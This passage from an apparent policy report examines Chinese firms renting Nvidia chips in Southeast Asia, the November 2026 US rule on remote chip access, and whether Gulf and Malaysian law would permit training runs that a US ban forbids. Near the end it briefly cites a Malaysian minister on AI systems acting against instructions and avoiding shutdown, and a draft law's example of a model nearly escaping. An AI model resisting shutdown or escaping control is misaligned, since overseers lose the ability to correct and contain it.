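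Aolani had committed to about 80 megawatts in Malaysia for 2026, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026). In September it announced 22,000 more chips for Malaysia and the Philippines, which would bring its total above 48,000 (LiveNews.co.nz, *Aolani Collaborates With NVIDIA to Expand AI Factory Infrastructure Across Southeast Asia*, 2026). That implies it already had or expected about 26,000. The announcement mentions customers across Southeast Asia but doesn't name ByteDance, so ByteDance's share is unknown and could be as high as 100%.

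DayOne, a Singapore data-center company, earned 69 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from a single customer, which Reuters presumes is ByteDance (황, 2026, *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상*). In October, DayOne still secured about $3.67 billion in additional financing for Johor.

Chinese companies also leased chips outside Southeast Asia. A Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance leased more than 2,000 Nvidia B200s in Norway from the British company Nscale and accounted for 73 percent of Nscale's 2025 revenue, according to *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026). Nscale also agreed to give Tencent, another large Chinese technology company, the use of 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia, according to *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which cites a Financial Times report based on unnamed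 sources. Those chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in about 19 days.

Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia by November 2025, according to Financial Times sources who said they had direct knowledge of the work. TechSpot adds that the shift to training abroad had been steady since April, when Washington restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Neither report links a specific model to a specific data center.

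The most specific claim concerns Moonshot, a Beijing startup. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote on X that Moonshot had trained its models on a cluster of GB300s in Thailand. He also accused it of copying an Anthropic model on a large scale by training on its answers. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Kimi K3 was later one of two models that supplied most of the final demonstrations for K2-Horizon, the best Emirati model. If Kratsios was right about Thailand, chips that Moonshot couldn't import indirectly helped build K2-Horizon too. The US government has its own intelligence sources, but Caijing's account gives no evidence for his accusation beyond the post.

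### Renting and diversion

Most of the renting was lawful because US export controls dealt mainly with the movement of goods, and no chip crossed a border when a Chinese engineer sent a job to chips in Johor. Biden's January 2025 rule would have restricted the practice, but Trump dropped the rule, according to Oninvest's *Alibaba and ByteDance move AI training overseas*. BIS could have attached conditions to chip exports, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that it had historically not used that authority, probably because officials did not yet think remote access threatened security.

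Caijing lists three ways a Chinese company could still break the rules: renting restricted computing power while on an American blacklist, hiding its identity from the provider, or taking the chips to China. The May 2025 policy on training for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction also applied. A commercial developer that rented openly from a provider that had bought its chips honestly broke none of these rules.

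The lease is therefore only part of the legal question. ByteDance's contract in Norway looks like ordinary renting, since Nscale is a British company with other customers. Megaspeed is a harder case because American rules since 2023 have also aimed to stop intermediaries from acquiring restricted chips for Chinese companies. A provider that buys chips with a Chinese customer's deposits and pledges equipment back to that customer is close to being such an intermediary. If Megaspeed's true headquarters was in China, its suppliers needed licences from the beginning, but Reuters couldn't find out whether anyone had obtained them. Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex on 23 November over the risk of diversion, which doesn't settle whether past purchases were illegal. Alibaba says Apex never diverted chips.

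Diversion means the chips themselves went somewhere the rules don't allow. Two people told The New York Times that chips meant for data centers like the one in Johor were sometimes smuggled into China. Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang (Free Malaysia Today, *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, 2026). But the Megaspeed records don't show hardware reaching China.

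Trade statistics suggest that some hardware reached China through Malaysia, though they don't show who sent it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Countries often record the same trade differently, but that can't easily explain a gap of more than $3 billion.

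The Malaysian government has looked into both practices. The Wall Street Journal reported that in March 2025 Chinese engineers flew in with hard drives full of data to build models in Malaysian data centers. In June, the government said it was checking the story (Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025)). This was a form of renting, since the chips stayed in Malaysia.

The second inquiry is more serious. On 13 November 2026 the trade ministry said it was working with customs to determine whether Speedmatrix's chips had been re-exported, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). Officials had already visited data centers that Speedmatrix occupied, but the ministry described those visits as routine monitoring. A visit can show that the racks are full that day, but customs records are better evidence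 of what happened to servers that never arrived.

### How much computing power moved

Estimates of the total are rough, and some of them cover rentals all over the world.

| What the estimate covers | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad by Chinese companies (ChinaTalk) | 1.03 million | 0.6–1.8 million |
| Rented abroad by Chinese companies (King) | Probably near 0.67 million | 0.67–9 million |
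| Smuggled into China through 2025 (Epoch AI) | 0.66 million | 0.29–1.6 million |
| All computing power available to China (ChinaTalk) | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

ChinaTalk's figure for renting comes from a simulation. Its analyst gave each known project a range of possible sizes, added a multiplier, largely a guess, for undiscovered projects, and drew random values many times. A second ChinaTalk analyst estimated how much computing Chinese models would need and also arrived at a total of 2.8 million, but warned that both estimates might be wrong in ways that cancel out (ChinaTalk).

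The upper estimate in King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) is a maximum that counts every chip in the world that a cloud company could have rented to anyone. The lower estimate comes from deals that journalists have confirmed, and King thinks the true figure is close to it. Garcia Herrero cites a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented capacity makes up 23 percent of China's computing power in 2026. ChinaTalk's numbers imply 37 percent.

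About two thirds of the computing that Chinese companies rent overseas is in Southeast Asia, according to Garcia Herrero. If that share applies to the central estimates from King and ChinaTalk, Chinese companies were renting between 450,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents in the region by the spring of 2026. By comparison, the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi can hold about 250,000. Any amount in that range could support several large developers at once.

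Smuggled chips are a separate quantity because they are physically in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) bases its estimate of smuggled chips partly on indictments and press investigations, which alone account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Renting probably supplied more computing power than smuggling, but the ranges overlap so much that smuggling could have supplied more.

### What it did for Chinese models

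The Carnegie Endowment concludes that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Alibaba may have done so because its equipment in China is less suited to training. Its data center at Zhangbei, in northern China, has 169 megawatts of IT power but only about 32,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei*. Epoch thinks the site is full of H20s, which are fairly good at running finished models but poor at training. The 1,055 Blackwell systems in Apex's deposits would have given Alibaba about six times as much computing power as Zhangbei while using less electricity.

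Chinese chips couldn't easily fill the gap. Garcia Herrero puts Huawei's Ascend 950DT and a rival chip from Cambricon 55 to 75 percent below the four-year-old H100. Caijing reports that China has plenty of ordinary computing power but a persistent shortage of the kind that very large models need. Many companies therefore adopted what the industry calls "train abroad, infer at home".

Latency, the delay on a connection between China and a distant data center, seems not to be a serious obstacle to large training runs on rented chips. Only the engineers' instructions and the logs they read cross that connection, and a delay of a tenth of a second makes no difference to either. ChinaTalk doubts that the chips were much use for such runs because of latency, but a reader commenting under the article disagreed on the same grounds and suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad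 were the bigger obstacle. The number of chips at any one site also limits how large a run can be.

How much better the models became is harder to establish, because nobody can compare them with the ones Alibaba would have trained at home. DeepSeek-V3, one of the best Chinese models of 2024, took about 3.3×10²⁴ operations. The 18,000 H200s that Speedmatrix may have run for Alibaba could do that in just over five days. A single strong model therefore needed only a small part of the offshore capacity. The rest would have let developers try more ideas, repeat failed runs, do more reinforcement learning and train larger models. These all help developers build better models, but a company short of chips has to ration them.

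### What carries over to a ban on training

A developer escaping a ban on training could copy much of this. The Chinese companies kept their researchers at home and needed only technicians in Johor, so Malaysia's weakness in building its own models didn't matter. Suppliers also appeared quickly. According to Free Malaysia Today, Nvidia approved Megaspeed as a partner within four days of the company's creation, and Megaspeed later became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

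Outsiders knew little about the renting. After three years, published estimates of its scale still differ by a factor of ten or more, although thousands of people must have known about it. A run of 10²⁵ operations on 18,000 chips for 16 days would be a small part of the total. Kratsios's statement about Thailand suggests that governments see more than researchers do. But the Carnegie Endowment thinks Chinese companies prefer third countries to American data centers because Washington can collect intelligence more easily at home. An American developer with something to hide would have the same reason to prefer third countries.

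The similarity doesn't extend to the home government's attitude. Beijing didn't object to Alibaba training a large model and wanted the result. When Kratsios accused Moonshot, the Chinese foreign ministry defended the country's AI industry the next day. Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion toward a ByteDance loan, 64 percent of the total, reportedly to finance data centers in Southeast Asia. CAICT, a research academy linked to the Chinese government, surveyed the region's computing market and looked for openings for expansion abroad. According to Lee's *Chinese AI giants bypass US chip curbs with Southeast Asian compute hubs*, Beijing did order companies to stop using foreign chips to develop models. But the order concerned dependence on American hardware, and engineers working in Johor didn't risk prison for the kind of model they were training.

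Under the Sanders–Casar bill, an American engineer who helped train a forbidden model would risk up to 20 years in prison. An American company would therefore have to persuade its staff to work in secret or to leave the country, probably for good. Alibaba could train a model in Malaysia and sell it in China right away, and that income paid for the next lease. An American company that trained a forbidden model in Johor could presumably not sell it in the United States, where it had earned most of its revenue, so it would need other customers or an investor who wanted the model for something besides sales.

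Malaysia also had an easier decision than a host would have under a training ban. Washington objected to Chinese companies having the chips, but neither it nor anyone else had said that the models were too dangerous to train. Hosting Chinese developers was a commercial opportunity with some diplomatic risk, and American companies were investing in Malaysia as well. If Congress had banned a project as a danger to humanity, a government that accepted it would also have to consider the danger to its own population.

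Finally, the practice depended on American tolerance. Nvidia wanted the sales, and in 2022 its sales team introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang, according to The Information. BIS did not restrict renting until November 2026, when it brought data centers with large Chinese customers under its licensing rules. By 13 November, while the rule was still in draft, banks had stopped about half of the financing deals for planned data centers in Malaysia, according to executives quoted in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026).

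## The November 2026 American rule on renting computing power abroad

Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed an American licence to send advanced AI chips to any data center in the world if they know it will let a Chinese company use the equivalent of more than about 760 H100s. Alibaba appears to have been renting about 24 times that much computing power in Johor.

Under BIS's May 2026 guidance, ByteDance couldn't get around the controls by buying chips through a unit in Singapore, but that unit could still rent them from someone else.

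### How an export rule reaches a rented chip

BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. In related opinions, the agency said a company could let foreigners run software on its American server without this counting as an export, as long as they couldn't download it.

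Under the new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still licenses the chips rather than the rental, but whether the chips need a licence now depends on who will use them over the network. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies to exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country. A transfer can take place without anyone touching a chip, because in export law the word covers any change of user or purpose.

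American rules can still apply to Nvidia's chips even though Taiwanese factories make most of them and other companies build them into servers. BIS claims authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule keeps that claim's worldwide reach. Export law usually exempts foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but a company that knows about a prohibited use can't rely on that exemption here.

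BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". It also makes claims about the legal status of earlier data centers with Chinese remote users, and Morrison Foerster considers those claims contestable. The outcome of that dispute matters to any provider that relied on the 2009 opinion when it signed its contracts.

BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS filed the text on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the details, including the size limit, could still change.

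### What triggers the licence

A supplier needs the licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips are going to a data center with large Chinese customers. In export law, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that this is the case, so a company can't protect itself by not asking. BIS also expects data centers, foundries and chip exporters to check their customers thoroughly, including for indirect Chinese ownership or control.

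The rule covers a customer if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a Group D:5 country. That group includes China, Russia and Iran, and BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China. Incorporating elsewhere doesn't exempt a customer. Alibaba's parent company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands but runs its business from Hangzhou, so its Singapore subsidiaries count as Chinese.

A Chinese company that really moved its head office would be harder to classify. *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data centre boom, shares tumble* (Latiff and Kok, 2026) describes how Chinese firms "Singapore-wash" by setting up there to reduce the risks of US-China tension. If a company's founders and head office were in Singapore but Chinese investors owned most of its shares, providers would have to look into that ownership. The company might still escape the licence requirement, which depends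 on where it is headquartered.

The licence requirement applies only when a data center provides more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP) to Chinese customers. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. In its explanation, BIS refers to "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another, so it is unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all of them combined. A cautious provider with ten small Chinese customers would add their rentals together.

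An operator can't stay under the limit by spreading chips over several buildings, because BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two buildings with 400 H100s each for Chinese customers are each far below the limit, but if they are linked, their total is about 12.6 million TPP and the operator needs a licence.

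It is less clear how the rule applies to unrelated providers. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten companies without any of them exceeding the limit. If the developer then joined the ten clusters over the internet for one training run, BIS might argue that they had become linked, but no provider would necessarily know. Training across ten sites is slow, but separate clusters are still good for small experiments and for the part of reinforcement learning in which many copies of a model attempt tasks.

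The rule also covers data centers that change customers. Suppose an operator in Johor buys 5,000 chips for a European bank, the bank leaves two years later, and Alibaba wants to rent them. The chips stay where they are, but their use has changed, so the operator needs a licence before Alibaba can use them. According to Morrison Foerster, this holds even if the operator had no part in the original export. Without this provision, a company could import chips for an innocent customer, then replace that customer a month later.

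### The deadline for existing customers

Data centers that served large Chinese customers before the rule was published have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. A pending application would presumably not be enough, because the wording requires them to have the licence by then. BIS will review applications case by case, so it has not committed to refusing them.

A data center that carries on without a licence will "face future export restrictions", which could block its next shipment of chips. BIS may have chosen this penalty because an operator that keeps serving an old customer isn't exporting or transferring anything. Losing access to Nvidia's next generation of chips would be a severe penalty for a data center that plans to grow, but a much milder one for an operator with a full building and no plans to expand.

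The delay also leaves time for a large training run. A Chinese developer that began a 90-day run in Johor on 19 November could finish it as the deadline arrived. Ninety days on the 18,000 H200s that Alibaba may have been renting would be long enough for a run on the scale of GPT-5.

### The exemption for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which videos a social media user sees or which products an online shop suggests. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasons that these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption is valuable to ByteDance, whose main product, TikTok, depends on such a system, and to Alibaba's shopping sites.

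Recommender systems and language models run on the same chips. A provider could rent 5,000 chips to ByteDance for recommending videos, and ByteDance's engineers could start training a language model on them the same day. The provider could tell the two workloads apart by inspecting them closely, but cloud customers generally expect it not to look. It may therefore have to either accept the customer's promise about how it will use the chips or monitor that use in a way the customer would dislike.

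The exemption is also the only part of this licence requirement that depends on what the chips are used for. Outside the exemption, the requirement applies in the same way to a Chinese company whether it trains a new model, uses an old one to answer customers' questions or predicts the weather.

### What fits under the limit

An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The limit therefore works out as:

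12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

That is 95 ordinary servers with eight chips each. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 because the two chips differ mainly in memory.

BIS counts a chip at whichever bit length gives the highest TPP. For the B300 that is 4 bits, at which it performs about 15,000 trillion operations a second in Nvidia's GB300 systems. This gives 60,000 TPP and a limit of 200 chips. At 16 bits it performs about 2,500 trillion operations a second, which would give 40,000 TPP and a limit of 300 chips. GB300 systems usually come in racks of 72, so a provider could rent a Chinese customer two full racks without a licence, but not three. At the prices in Megaspeed's records, three racks cost about $10 million.

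A cluster of 760 H100s that ran for 90 days at 40 percent of peak speed would perform:

760 chips × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 × 7.8×10⁶ seconds ≈ 2.4×10²⁴ operations

| Largest cluster without a licence | H100 | B300 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP per chip | 15,800 | 60,000 |
| Number of chips | 760 | 200 |
| 16-bit operations in 90 days | 2.4×10²⁴ | 1.6×10²⁴ |
| Time to reach 10²⁵ operations | About 380 days | About 580 days |

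The limit allows more training on the older chip because it counts the B300's 4-bit speed, which most training methods can't use. A developer that did nearly all its training at 4 bits, with the same efficiency, could perform about 9×10²⁴ operations on the 200 B300s, still slightly below the Sanders–Casar bill's line of 10²⁵.

A Chinese company can still do useful work just under the limit. The flagship K2-Horizon model would take about 96 days to train on 760 H100s, and DeepSeek-V3 a little over four months. Both figures assume that almost nothing goes wrong and leave out the failed experiments that come before a good run. A model on the scale of GPT-5 would take more than six years, by which time it would be obsolete.

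The limit seems well placed if the aim is to stop Chinese companies from training leading models abroad while sparing small businesses and university groups. All the large rentals that journalists have described exceed it. Tencent's 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia come to 360 million TPP, 30 times the limit. Even ByteDance's lease of some 2,000 B200s in Norway is about six times the limit.

### The licence requirement for five countries

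Another part of the rule applies even if there is no Chinese customer. Companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. The commerce secretary can add any other country after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

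Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, as are foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is American. In exchange, the shipments must be reported to BIS. Stan says the reports are monthly, and Morrison Foerster says the duty falls on whoever exports or transfers the chips.

The two licence requirements are separate, so a company can be exempt from one and subject to the other. For a data center in Johor they combine like this:

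| Owner of the chips | Large customer | Licence because of the country? | Licence because of the customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American cloud company | American developer | No, with reports | No |
| American cloud company | Chinese developer | No, with reports | Yes |
| Malaysian cloud company | Malaysian developer | Yes | No |
| Malaysian cloud company | Chinese developer | Yes | Yes |

Oracle can therefore ship chips to its own data center in Johor without a licence for Malaysia, but it needs one if ByteDance will use a large cluster there. Nscale, which has no American parent, would need a licence for new chips in Indonesia whoever the customer was. The customer rule applies everywhere, so it also covers G42 and the other approved entities in the UAE, even though they can receive chips without a licence.

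This gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors. They can promise a customer in Johor that the chips will arrive, while a Malaysian company first has to ask Washington for permission. An American developer that wanted to train abroad would lose very little, since it could rent from an American company or ship its own chips.

Whether chips need a licence depends on where they are sent, not on the billing address. Latiff and Kok report that Singapore's government said in February 2025 that Nvidia booked 22 percent of its chip sales to entities with operations in Singapore, but only 1 percent physically came there. Most of the chips ordered through Singapore therefore needed no licence for Singapore, but they may need one for the country where they ended up.

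The rule would also make it harder for a host to avoid Nvidia by designing its own chips. A foundry that makes an advanced chip for an unapproved designer has to presume that the chip is a controlled data-center chip. BIS has now removed some of the ways to rebut that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent is located. A Malaysian company that wanted a Taiwanese foundry to make an AI chip would probably still end up dealing with BIS.

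### Penalties for countries that tolerate evasion

In this rule, the Commerce Department threatens governments as well as companies, the usual targets of export controls. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict their exports to the United States, impose new licence requirements for chips, or lower their status in the export control system. It may also blacklist foreigners involved in evasion or temporarily bar them from receiving American exports.

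The threat to trade is the most serious of these for Malaysia, because its trade and investment ties with the United States are worth much more than a few Chinese tenants in Johor. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has put Malaysia's exports to the United States at RM100 billion, about $25 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026). The United States is also Malaysia's largest foreign investor, with about RM60 billion in the latest figures, compared with about RM38 billion each from China and Singapore, as Mustaffa reports.

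But BIS's explanation doesn't make clear what a government has to do to "tolerate" evasion. Malaysia could be at risk for refusing to investigate a suspicious data center, or merely for failing to find one. The vagueness probably makes the threat more effective against a government that wants to stay on good terms with Washington, because that government can't tell how much cooperation is enough.

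### How the host governments replied

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data-center operators should comply with the rule because the United States regarded the chips as strategic assets, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He planned to inform all 117 approved projects once Washington had explained the requirements, particularly those on licensing and services to third parties. He also presented the rule as an advantage because it would give investors "clear direction".

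When Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and six related entities a few days later, the Malaysian trade ministry went further and had the country's investment authority tell data-center operators not to host the seven, lease them space or provide them with services. The ministry said Malaysia would not let anyone use it to get around export controls. The response came eight days after the rule's filing, despite a great deal of Chinese investment in Malaysia, so it is fairly strong evidence of how the country behaves when Washington names the companies it objects to.

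Singapore's response was similar but more reserved. Its trade and communications ministries said on 17 November that they were studying the measure and contacting the American authorities. They added that they did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' export controls.

Anwar was less accommodating than his trade minister. In late November he said the curbs wouldn't change Malaysia's relations with China and that he generally found Beijing easier to deal with, according to The Straits Times' *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia’s China ties* (2026). On 1 December he told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but not on companies from China or any other country. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he had told President Trump the same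 at a meeting in Manila.

Anwar was talking about chip production and Chinese investment in Malaysia, not about who may rent Nvidia chips in Johor. He accepted the condition that American companies making chips in Malaysia may export them only to the United States. He rejected any demand that would stop Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and producing chips there for their own markets. Still, his statement suggests that Malaysia would resist a general demand to keep Chinese companies out, and he might later extend that resistance to Chinese data-center tenants.

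By 6 December the government was still negotiating. Anwar had sent two ministers to ask chip manufacturers about the effects, which he said could reach tens of thousands of workers. He had also discussed the problem with Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, and hoped the members of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, would take a common position. Four of the five countries on the list are members, and a joint position would give them somewhat more leverage than each has alone.

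### Doubts about enforcement

Malaysia's own trade minister, Johari, raised the clearest doubts about enforcement. On 1 December he said the authorities were struggling to enforce the new rules because they lacked proper records of chip customers in the country, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). He asked Washington for the names of the companies importing the chips. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that the request was meant to stop unauthorized re-exports to China.

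The request is also politically useful, because it is hard to accuse a government of tolerating evasion while it waits for a list it has asked for. According to Ariffin (2026), *US chip curbs*, a video report from the same day, Malaysia was still seeking clarification before implementing the controls. Johari had said in November that he had received no evidence of illegal re-exports by tenants of Malaysian data centers and wouldn't act on accusations alone.

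If Malaysia gets the list of importers, inspectors can look for missing chips by comparing Nvidia's deliveries with the servers in the racks. But the importers' names won't show who is using the remaining chips, because remote users appear in the cloud company's contracts and network records. A Chinese developer could rent through a shell company in a third country, and the provider might truthfully say that its customer was not Chinese.

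Analysts at MBSB Bank expected the checks to affect this kind of business most. They wrote that facilities with Chinese AI customers or opaque chip-rental arrangements might face longer licensing and customer verification. Nobody can yet say how many hidden customers the checks will reveal, because existing providers don't need their licences until February.

### The reaction of investors

Investors sold data-center stocks in response to the rule. On 17 November, shares of YTL Power, which works with Nvidia on data centers in Malaysia, fell nearly 10 percent, and those of its parent company, YTL, fell 8 percent. The exchange suspended intraday short selling in five data-center stocks, according to The Star's *Data centre-related stocks under pressure with five counters triggering IDSS suspension* (2026), which called the sell-off a knee-jerk reaction. Several Japanese and Taiwanese suppliers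 of data-center equipment lost more than 5 percent.

The rule caused only part of the falls. Jensen Huang's exit from Nvidia and the Megaspeed affair had already made investors nervous about the region, and banks were halting Malaysian financing deals before BIS filed the text. But prices moved so much in a day that the rule must have contained something investors hadn't expected.

The people closest to the projects disagree about the damage. Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy, told Mustaffa that capital "has not fled the market, but has become more selective", and that projects relying heavily on Chinese customers could struggle to raise money. A former manager of a Malaysian project thought up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia might never come about. This is one anonymous guess, but it isn't absurd, given that roughly a third of the region's large data centers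 have Chinese owners or customers.

If the gloomier view is right, the region will have land, power contracts and half-finished buildings without tenants. American companies could take these over cheaply, and they need no licence to ship chips to themselves. The rule might then increase the capacity available to an American developer in Johor while reducing the total.

### Control by customer and scale

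BIS has shown that a government can regulate the remote use of chips in another country based on who the customer is and how much computing power it gets. It did so without a treaty or the host country's consent, three days after filing the text. Regulating remote use is therefore legally easier than it looked when BIS held that its rules didn't cover cloud computing.

An administration enforcing a ban on training could copy much of this rule. It would need to cover a different group instead of Chinese customers, perhaps every customer without a training licence, and choose a new size limit. A run of 10²⁵ operations in 90 days takes about 3,200 H100s, or 51 million TPP. The present limit for Chinese customers is less than a quarter of that, so BIS already tries to track smaller amounts of equipment than it would have to find under such a ban.

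Telling forbidden work from permitted work would be harder. The rule requires most Chinese customers above the limit to have a licence whatever they compute, so a provider mainly has to find out who they are. Under a training ban, thousands of lawful customers would be using clusters of the same size to run finished models or simulate the climate. Providers would have to find out what each cluster was computing, as they already must for recommender systems, and a developer breaking the ban could describe a training run as inference.

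For now, the rule does not limit training by anyone else. An American cloud company in Johor needs a licence to supply 800 H100s for a Chinese translation company, but not to supply 100,000 for an American laboratory building a system to design its own successor, as long as BIS gets its monthly report on the chips.

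## What the host countries' own laws permit

If Congress banned large training runs, the current laws of the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia would still allow a developer to carry one out there. None of the three countries limits the size or abilities of a model, or requires developers to register training runs or test the resulting models for dangerous abilities. Malaysia is drafting a law that would add some duties, and the two Gulf states have published voluntary guidelines.

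| Duty on someone training a large model | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register the model or the run | None | None | None |
| Test it for safety | None | None, only guidelines | Proposed for high-risk systems |
| Report AI incidents | None | None | Proposed, including near misses |
| Stay under a compute limit | None | None | None |
| Protect personal data | Law of 2021, detailed rules missing | Law in force and enforced | General data law |
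| Respect copyright in training data | General copyright law | General copyright law | General copyright law, with more duties proposed |

### The Gulf states

*AI laws and regulation in United Arab Emirates*, a survey by the international law firm CMS, finds no dedicated AI law in force or on the way there. A 2018 law on "projects of future nature" lets the government grant interim licences for new technology, so it could authorise an unusual project quickly. A charter from June 2024 sets out principles such as transparency and accountability.

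The UAE's data protection law is less strict in practice than on paper. It should affect almost any large training run, because text collected from the web is full of personal information. But the government has never issued the regulations that would explain when a company may process personal data or send it abroad, according to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026). It has also never clearly named a regulator for private companies. The financial free zones in Dubai and Abu Dhabi enforce their own data rules, so a developer registered there would face more supervision than one on the mainland.

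The UAE's rules may change. In June 2026 it merged three offices into a federal authority for AI and data. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority* lists proposing legislation among the authority's functions. According to Al Tamimi & Company's *UAE establishes new federal authority for AI and data*, the result could be anything from a comprehensive AI law to voluntary standards.

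On 8 December the UAE issued a decree-law on AI that covers only its use by federal entities, according to Emirates 24|7's *UAE issues federal decree-law regulating use of AI in government entities* (2026). A federal ministry that trained its own model might have to follow it. The decree-law probably doesn't apply to TII and MBZUAI, which trained the Falcon and K2-Horizon models, because they belong to the emirate of Abu Dhabi rather than the federal government.

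Saudi Arabia has no AI law either, and CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* reports that the government hasn't announced a formal process for making one. The kingdom's data and AI authority has written guidelines on ethics, generative AI and deepfakes, but they aren't binding unless another law makes them so. The authority would presumably supervise large training runs, and it has also carried them out itself to develop ALLaM, the national language model.

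The binding Saudi rules cover data and computing facilities. The data authority enforces the personal data law, a cybersecurity agency sets security controls for regulated organizations, and the communications regulator oversees cloud services and data centers. A developer in Riyadh would therefore have to handle personal information in its training data lawfully and make sure its data center operator had the right licence, but it wouldn't have to disclose that the model it was training could help design a virus.

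### Malaysia's draft law

Malaysia's existing AI guidance describes responsible conduct but does not make anyone legally responsible, according to CyberPeace's *Malaysia's First AI Law Is Coming. Here's What's Actually in It*. The government began consulting on a replacement, the AI Governance Bill, on 10 July 2026 and hoped to finish the bill that year. In September, the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said it might be delayed until the first quarter of 2027 (The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027* (2026)). In October, he expected to introduce it early in 2027 (The Star's *Gobind* (2026)).

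According to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia public consultation on the AI Governance Bill* (2026), the bill proposed in the consultation paper would cover systems designed, developed or used in Malaysia, from early development onward, and would count whoever trains a model as a developer. It would therefore apply to some models that are trained in Malaysia but never used there.

The paper sorts systems into three tiers:

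- Systems that someone develops or deploys with the intent to cause harm would be illegal.
- Systems that create a risk of harm without that intent would be high-risk. Their developers would have to assess the risk, document it, keep humans in control and monitor the system.
- Everything else would be low-risk, with little more than a duty to consider the bill's general principles.

Harm means death, bodily injury, unlawful loss of a fundamental liberty, or a breach of any written law.

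A laboratory trying to build a system that designs its own successor doesn't intend to kill anyone, so its work would presumably be high-risk at most and could go ahead after the laboratory completed the paperwork. Most training runs that American legislators want to ban would be legal in Johor even under the new law, unless the final bill is much stricter than the paper.

The bill's duties could still be inconvenient for a developer that had come to Johor to avoid attention. Digital Policy Alert's *National AI Office opened consultation on AI Governance Bill including testing requirements* (2026) classifies the proposal as including mandatory testing. Developers would also have to report incidents, including near misses such as a model nearly escaping, to a new central authority with powers to investigate.

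It isn't clear how these duties would apply to the way foreigners use Johor now. A model that engineers in Hangzhou train on rented Malaysian chips might or might not count as "developed in Malaysia", since people in China make every decision. The data-center operator is in Malaysia and easy to find, but a developer is someone who shapes what a system can do, and an operator that only rents out machines doesn't. The bill could therefore put most of the duties on a company that has no office in the country. The paper also exempts systems used solely for national defense or security.

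Gobind told parliament on 28 October that the government was aware of AI systems that act against instructions and avoid being shut down, "as Anthropic has reported", according to Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti*, an article in Malay. In November he said Malaysia was setting up an AI safety institute for research and testing (Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026)). A minister who worries about systems that resist shutdown is unlikely to welcome a project that another country has banned for that reason, though the cabinet could overrule him.

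### Saudi Arabia's data embassies

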